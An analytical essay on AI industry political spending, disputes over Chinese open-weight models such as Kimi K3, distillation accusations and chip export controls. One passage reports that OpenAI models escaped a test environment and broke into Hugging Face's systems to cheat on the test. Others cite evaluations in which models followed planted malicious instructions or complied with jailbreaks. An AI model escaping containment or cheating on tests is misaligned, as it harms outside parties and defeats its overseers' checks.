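Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to publish safety information. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

Leading the Future made Bores its first target. In its opening advertisement, the group claimed that he "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill would create a patchwork of state rules, according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the final law but continued to oppose Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger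 version, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains.

By mid-February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic arm then entered with $450,000 in support of him. By the vote in June, the two groups' totals had reached about $8.2 million against him and $13.2 million for him. Other AI groups also helped Bores, bringing his support to nearly $19 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

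Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First outspent its opponent but failed to elect its candidate, and Leading the Future got a congressman who may vote much as Bores would have. A commentator quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. That is weak evidence, and $8 million could easily have mattered in a close race. But the attacks also made Bores better known, and nobody can know how he would have done without either side's money.

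Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about warning other legislators. Bores is the only candidate it spent a significant sum opposing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund, punished opponents and rewarded friends in both parties. The warning did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop. He attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state senate and won.

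### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest bet in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whom it backed with $5.2 million across the year. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The table shows the two networks' results in that race and four others covered by White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). In North Carolina, Alabama and Nebraska, the networks spent the money during the primaries.

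| Race | Network's position | Spending ($ million) | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Graham (R) | 5.2 | Lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future for Buckhout (R) | 0.5 | Lost |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First against Evans (R) | 0.6 | Evans lost |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First for Marques (R) | 1.0 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Ricketts (R) | 0.3 | Won |

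Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The swing to the Democrats explains them at least as well. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and four of the five races in the table. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but the technology's unpopularity would have hurt candidates with local projects whichever network supported them. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

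The networks' records looked much better by early July. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced one, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because a committee can raise its rate by choosing candidates who would win anyway. For example, Fox News reported that Leading the Future was backing three candidates in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had President Trump's endorsement.

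Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates. A fair test of the spending's effect would compare the results with forecasts made before the spending began. That comparison would still not measure what a donor gains by supporting a certain winner, who may be grateful and willing to take a meeting.

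### Does the money seek market protection?

Both networks say they want good national policy. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that it seeks a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws, citing its support for the final RAISE Act. Its donors also argue that heavy regulation could cost the United States its lead over China. Carson says companies cannot release powerful models with no government involvement, but he would accept a federal override of state laws if Congress passed comprehensive rules. The networks are therefore closer than their advertising battles suggest, and they differ mainly on how much Congress must require before it overrides the states.

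If Leading the Future's donors get a weak federal law that overrides state safety laws and goes against the public interest, that would be corrosive capture rather than market protection, because OpenAI's rivals would save money too. The donors could argue that one set of rules is easiest on small companies, which cannot afford lawyers for every state. That argument is weak in the case of the RAISE Act, which applies to large developers.

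Citation Needed notes that critics accuse Anthropic, Public First's main corporate donor, of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. In its July announcement, Anthropic asked for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of frontier models, and for government power to block dangerous releases. It also asked for tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation. These last two measures would hurt Chinese labs and other developers of cheap substitutes, so they are the most likely to protect Anthropic's market. The testing rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals first, and their effect on smaller firms would depend on which models the rules covered.

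Public First's choice of candidates only weakly supports the charge. The group put 56 percent of its spending behind Bores, whose law places duties on Anthropic as well as OpenAI and spares small developers. A company trying to shut out start-ups would have backed a different candidate. Carson also told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated, and they would gain nothing from an advantage for Anthropic. Still, most of the super PACs' money comes from anonymous donors, so outsiders can't check what else those donors might want.

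The advertisements seldom help to settle whether a donor wants safety or profit, since committees may use whatever message wins votes. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. The early attack on Bores's AI bill was an exception. Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran messages for and against Trump, depending on the audience. A candidate who wins on such advertisements has no mandate from voters on AI but knows which network paid for them.

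## How are security arguments used against Chinese and open-weight models?

AI companies seldom mention AI in their campaign advertisements, but they do in their requests to officials, many of which appeal to national security. Frontier labs have cited competition with China as a reason both to restrict Chinese models and to free American labs from state laws. The leading Chinese models tend to be open-weight and often cost American businesses less than closed ones. Limiting their use might make the country safer, and it would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from some of their cheapest competitors.

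### The 2025 submissions to the White House

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a national plan for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a free open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. In OpenAI's response, its vice president of global affairs called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" (Lehane, 2025). He warned that the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. He cited Chinese law as evidence, but the law shows only that the state can give DeepSeek orders, not that it runs the company. The warning about data applies only to people who use DeepSeek's own service. A business that runs the downloaded model on its own computers sends DeepSeek no data, although a manipulated model could still harm it.

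OpenAI proposed narrower limits than this description might suggest. Lehane wanted the government to sort countries into three tiers, with China and its allies in the lowest. For data centres in the friendliest tier, he listed possible security requirements, including a ban on Chinese equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". He did not ask the government to stop American businesses from using DeepSeek.

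Another of Lehane's requests would have helped large labs more directly. He wanted faster approval for AI companies to sell to federal agencies. To qualify, a company might have to be incorporated in the United States and have its own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test, such as a widely used exam of general knowledge. A start-up that built a secure product on someone else's model would fail the ranking condition, even though a high rank on a knowledge exam does not concern security. Some of his other conditions do, such as a recent test by outside hackers.

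Lehane also used China to argue for relief from American law. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would give the Chinese companies an advantage. He proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, whose members would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He also wrote that if Chinese developers could train on everything while American ones lost the protection of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

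In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It appealed to "global AI competition" and national security, and named China in a complaint about patents. Anthropic (2025) cited DeepSeek's R1 model to argue for testing. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the intent was plainly malicious, but conceded that R1 had no abilities that directly threatened national security. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, "foreign or domestic", which would include its own.

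OpenAI could consistently ask for both restriction and relief, because someone who thinks the worst outcome is a Chinese lead in AI will want to slow China down and speed American labs up. But this argument supports almost any measure that helps American labs, whether or not the public gains from it. Lehane had a point about enforcement, but a federal law with the same duties as the state laws would also end the patchwork. OpenAI instead asked for a voluntary scheme, which would have saved it the cost of both the duties and the patchwork.

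### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text models, at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Within three days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

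David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, used K3 to argue for deregulation. He wrote that America was hindering itself with rules that China would not follow, and blamed "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. On 19 July Sacks went further and wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

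Around the same time, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a widely shared post about K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* quotes him as calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that Ball expected free models to discourage investment in new frontier models. Ball also suspected that the Trump administration would eventually see the advantage of creating regulatory risk around Chinese open models, so that companies would avoid them out of fear of later trouble with the government.

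it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* presented this remark as a call for such a policy, whereas Stout treated it as a prediction. In form it is a prediction, since Ball wrote about what he suspected officials would conclude. But he expected them to "realize" that this was their best strategy, which comes close to agreeing with it, if it-daily, a German outlet, has preserved his wording. Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open models. Either way, an executive's post on social media does not show that OpenAI asked the government for anything.

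Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (20 July 2026) reported that some officials wanted to revive earlier plans against Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The White House had considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Two security offices had considered a public advisory about Chinese labs. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation had stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

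Axios reported that labs had asked for a ban, but on weak evidence. One unnamed source, described as close to the administration, said that "leading AI labs or their allies" came every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. Axios named no lab and cited no document, and an "ally" could be an investor or a think tank. It also did not connect these visits to the specific plans that officials had considered. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) repeats the claim but credits it to Axios, so it does not independently confirm it.

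There is better evidence that the labs were warning officials about open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were doing so, although an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, denied taking part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He denied only his own involvement, so his statement and the unnamed source's account could both be true.

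On 22 July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. But Kratsios also said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation, treating how a developer made a model as a separate question from whether it should publish the weights.

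Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions on distillation.

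OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both sell mostly closed models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signers on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported more than 270 a day later. This shows broad opposition to a general ban on open weights, but the letter never mentions China. A company could sign it and still support sanctions on Moonshot, so the signatures of OpenAI and Google are little evidence of what they want for Chinese models.

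Anthropic still did not sign. In a company statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He conceded that keeping American businesses from using such models would protect American AI companies from competition, and said it would not stop bad actors. He asked instead for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing, all of which Anthropic also sought when it announced its July gift to Public First Action. He wanted the tests to cover both open and closed models.

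Amodei's concession deserves some weight, because he was rejecting a policy that would have helped his own company. But he made it under pressure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout from the letter, and Sacks was among those accusing it of using safety to defend its business. Anthropic's 2025 submission is better evidence of consistency, because it already asked for chip controls and government testing, though it would have made tests compulsory only if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security.

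### Would restricting Chinese models make Americans safer?

Supporters of restricting Chinese models on security grounds need to show that the models are dangerous, that keeping American businesses from using them would reduce the danger, and that no narrower measure would work as well.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that a version of R1 was 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker, which led it to simulate phishing and data theft. When testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent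 of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones.

These weaknesses are good reasons not to let a DeepSeek model handle a company's email or payments, but they do not show that anyone planted a backdoor, since careless training could also produce them. The test results also raise the question of why a ban would be necessary. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average, yet use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Either customers valued something the tests did not measure, such as control over their own data, or they did not know about the flaws, in which case publishing the test results would help.

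Kimi models have come closer to the frontier. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but still behind the leading American ones. The following July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3's hacking abilities for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an attack on a simulated network that had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

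K3 did worse on harder problems. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which grades how well models turn software flaws into attacks, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. In 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. But K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

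In July, the most dangerous hacking abilities were still in American closed models, whose developers can refuse requests and close accounts. But Uren cites an estimate by Britain's institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If the estimate applies to these tasks, open-weight models could match the July results of the best closed ones between November 2026 and February 2027. People who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, expects the spread of such models to bring a boom in entrepreneurship along with "various unknown unknowns". He co-founded Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, but the government tests support his concern.

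The argument for restriction is weaker when it claims that limits on American businesses would reduce these dangers. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can download the weights regardless of what American companies may use. Limits would also do little about Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He points out that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army. A ban on buying from Moonshot's own service would cost the company revenue it could spend on research, but a business that runs the free weights itself pays Moonshot nothing for access.

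Limits on business use would do more to address weaknesses that harm the user. If an airline's booking agent is easy to hijack, removing it protects the airline and its passengers. Some officials also fear that American companies will depend on Chinese AI. Open weights reduce that risk because a company keeps the models it has downloaded even if China stops publishing new versions. The company could still fall behind, though, if it had no good substitute.

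Narrower measures could address both problems. The government could keep models that fail security tests out of power grids and hospitals, or require companies to run Chinese models only on American servers. For hijacking, a security standard that covered every model would pass Stigler's test of the same safety with less private gain, since Chinese and American models alike would pass or fail on their security. OpenAI's 2025 warning was about critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, a much smaller category than all business use.

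A broad ban could also weaken cyber defence. In July 2026 some OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, examined more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model in this case, but defenders may not always need one, because closed labs could give verified defenders wider access to their models.

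It is also uncertain whether existing law would allow a ban. According to Axios, an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access. Stout disagrees, because the list restricts exports to the listed company and does not prevent Americans from downloading a public file. The government could try to ban the file under emergency economic powers, but the law granting those powers exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Rules for cloud services and government purchases would be easier to defend.

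### Did Moonshot copy its way to the frontier?

The accusation of distillation is separate from the argument about danger. A copied model is no more dangerous than an equally capable original, but copying lets a rival avoid much of the cost of research. Amodei argues that distillation also affects security because it saves computing power, which helps Chinese labs get around limits on chips and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier.

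According to Stout, Kratsios said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform designed to evade detection. Anthropic had separately disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is strong evidence of an organised effort to collect Claude's answers, if Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, but it does not show how much of K3's ability came from those answers.

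Several people who know the field doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. Uren reports that Ball, an OpenAI executive, did not think it could "be explained away by distillation", even though his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, thinks people overstate distillation's effect and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5 because it had been available only briefly.

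These doubts don't prove that Moonshot is innocent. The company could have distilled earlier Claude models, or used Fable only for the last stage of training. To settle the matter, investigators would need to compare Anthropic's account records with Moonshot's training data, or train a similar model without the copied answers and measure the difference. Kratsios presented neither kind of evidence when he publicly accused the company.

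Stout thinks labs should deal with distillation mainly by policing their own services, because they can see payments, account creation and patterns of questions before any regulator can. He argues that protecting labs from competitors after weak security let the copying happen would reduce their incentive to improve that security. But detection may be harder than he implies, because Anthropic's figures average under 700 exchanges per account, which could look like ordinary use if spread over several months. Some government help against fraudulent accounts would therefore be reasonable even if labs did their part.

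Part of the complaint against Chinese models is about trade. Under trade law, a state-backed company that sells below cost to damage a foreign industry is dumping, and the injured industry must produce evidence of underpricing and harm. Stout doubts that the charge fits free models, because Moonshot could hardly raise the price later to recover its losses. If American labs presented the same complaint as a security issue, they could seek protection without producing that evidence.

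### Could narrower rules amount to a ban?

In a headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning and considers it hypocritical for labs that trained on other people's work to complain about it. Advocates of open models told Axios that if the government treats distillation as theft, it may end up restricting models whose developers copied nothing. That could happen if officials acted on suspicion. Much text on the web now comes from chatbots, so a developer that trained on public pages might struggle to prove it had not copied a rival.

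A rule can avoid this problem by punishing specific conduct, such as opening thousands of accounts under false names, and by requiring the accuser to prove it. Amodei says he agrees with the open letter on targeted remedies for distillation. Anthropic and the signers therefore disagree less than it appeared from their public quarrel, though the details of a law could easily increase their disagreement.

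Mandatory testing could also put open-weight models at a disadvantage. Testers can fairly examine a closed model with its safeguards on, because customers cannot remove them, but they would have to examine an open-weight model without its safeguards, because anyone can remove them. A closed model could then pass while an equally capable open-weight model failed, and above a certain level of ability every open-weight model might fail. Whether testing rules would also favour large labs over small ones is a separate question.

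Amodei answers that the rules should exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and that testing should determine whether open weights add risk. He also mentions research on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. His strongest example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. If a model without safeguards can give that help, a test that stops its release works as intended, even if a competitor profits. His argument is less convincing for hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

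Testing would be harder to impose on Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that it would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. Without an agreement with China, an American regulator could not stop Moonshot from publishing an untested model. It could only forbid Americans to use it, which Amodei says would protect American companies without stopping bad actors.

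### What the government has done since

The administration backed away from a ban within weeks. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites New York Times reporting that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned their attention to American models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in early August officials were still negotiating over access to Chinese models and government purchases of them, separately from the administration's wider AI framework.

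If the Times is right, the most effective lobbying that summer came from companies that wanted open models to remain available. Many of them, such as Nvidia and start-ups that build on cheap models, also had money at stake. A lobbying victory, whether by these companies or by the closed labs, would not show that the winner was right about security.

According to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the government had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company by mid-November. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires a shift in policy, so at that point critics could accuse closed labs only of wanting to capture policy on Chinese models. The threat of action could still have helped the labs by scaring customers away from Chinese models, much as Ball had predicted. Any such effect was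 limited, because Chinese models were still gaining ground with American companies.

Pressure on American companies that use Chinese AI has continued. Two Republican House committee chairmen opened an investigation into the practice and wrote to Airbnb, among others. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service, told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through American providers, which keep its data separate. A disclosure that said only that a company uses Chinese AI would not distinguish Airbnb from a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China.

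## Who gains when chip exports to China are restricted?

The US government has restricted China's access to AI chips far more than Americans' access to Chinese models. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials have changed the limits several times. Anthropic wants tighter controls, while Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has campaigned for looser ones. Both companies argue that their preferred policy would keep the United States ahead.

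### What the controls cover

American regulators grade chips mainly by total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

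In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, and that summer it agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it offered to allow the H200 too, for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out in January through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but they now decide case by case for chips with a performance score below 21,000, a limit that still excludes Blackwell.

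The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), officials still refuse by default applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

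Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

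Far fewer chips reached China than were approved, partly because the Chinese government was also limiting imports. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, or a ninth of the number approved. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

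### The GAIN AI Act

In autumn 2025 Congress considered adding the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. It would have made chip makers fill American orders before supplying customers in China and other countries under arms embargoes. Coinlive's *Amazon Joins Microsoft In Backing Legislation To Restrict Nvidia Chip Exports* reports that officials would have had to refuse a licence for any chip scoring 4,800 or more while American buyers were waiting for it. That threshold would have covered the H200 but not the H20.

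Microsoft publicly supported the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report and Amazon declined to comment. Google and Meta had taken no position, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Anthropic also supported the bill, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. It had requested chip controls before, and it continued to do so even after the Commerce Department had used export controls against its own models.

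Amazon and Microsoft had commercial reasons to support the bill. They compete with foreign buyers for Nvidia's chips, and they design AI chips of their own. They also favoured a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). The clause would have made it easier for them to equip data centres abroad. The security argument for the clause is that an American company that keeps control of its chips can watch who uses them. But a Chinese lab that rents those chips over the internet gets much of the benefit of owning them, so the argument depends on how carefully the cloud company checks its customers.

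The bill's central rule makes more sense as a response to concern about American chip supply than to concern about the Chinese military. A chip is equally useful to a Chinese weapons programme whether or not an American company wanted to buy it, yet the bill would have let officials license the sale once American orders had been filled. Its supporters could answer that the size of the American lead is what matters. Redirecting a chip from a Chinese buyer to an American one widens the gap by two chips, while blocking the sale of a chip that no American wanted widens it by only one. This is a reasonable argument for giving American buyers priority in general, but it does little to justify exempting the largest cloud companies from licensing.

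Nvidia said that the GAIN AI Act would interfere with the market and stifle competition. David Sacks, the White House adviser, told the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, that it would have limited impact because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the government should concentrate on clean energy for data centres and on attracting engineers, but these policies are compatible with restricting exports.

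Congress left the measure out. Nvidia had increased its federal lobbying spending nearly eightfold in 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. That figure is probably too high for one bill. Nvidia reported spending about $1.3 million a quarter in early 2026, so $5 million looks like a full year's budget for every subject it lobbied on. The White House also opposed the measure, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved. Some of the bill's purpose survived in the January rule, which requires exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient but gives American buyers no claim of their own.

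### How the controls move money

A Chinese lab with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers, which helps the American labs that compete with it. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. But export controls do little to stop American cloud companies from running Kimi K3's published weights on chips they buy at home. The controls therefore protect closed labs from rivals that publish their weights mainly by slowing the training of the next model.

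The effect on American chip buyers depends on how much China would otherwise buy. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales equaled about 2.5 percent of its total revenue in the previous quarter, so redirecting those chips to American buyers would hardly have shortened their wait. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would have been worth about $85 billion at the same assumed price, close to Nvidia's total revenue for one quarter. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, but if both governments had allowed sales near that scale, Amazon and Microsoft would have faced serious competition for supply.

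Chip makers lose sales, though not necessarily as many as they claim. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell other buyers much of what it cannot sell to China, perhaps at a slightly lower price. The controls would cost it more if the AI boom slowed and left it with unsold chips. Nvidia also owns shares in some frontier labs, so it recovers a little of the loss if those labs gain from weaker Chinese competition. Companies that make chip-making machines are more exposed. Faisal reports that the Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

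Chinese chip makers gain because the restrictions reduce foreign competition in their home market, much as a tariff would. By August 2026 they already dominated that market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The American controls cannot be the only cause, because Beijing was also keeping Nvidia out. When Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s that month, it required them to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

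### Does a shortage of chips hold China back?

The best evidence that export restrictions hold back Chinese companies is what those companies do to get American chips. They have asked for millions of them, and some have rented them in other countries. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Smuggling is further evidence, since there would be little reason to take the legal risk if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

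Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models after nearly four years of export controls. This could mean that clever engineering makes up for a shortage of chips, or that Moonshot got access to restricted chips anyway. If Moonshot did use export-controlled servers in Thailand, as the White House's science adviser alleged, K3 is evidence for closing gaps in the controls rather than dropping them. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many chips Moonshot used to train K3 and where they were.

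Export controls could slow China's AI industry as a whole, which American labs compete with, while doing much less to stop a particular military project. A company that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people needs too many chips to smuggle or hide easily, but an army that wants a model for planning cyberattacks may need only a few thousand.

### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the problem, according to MPR News' *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a supply chain in which chips pass through computer makers and data centres before reaching "our customers'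 customers' customer", and insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials reportedly suspect one of its former executives of links to Chinese intelligence. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia had inspected shipments to Megaspeed until "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is investigating, but *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that one of its officials said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

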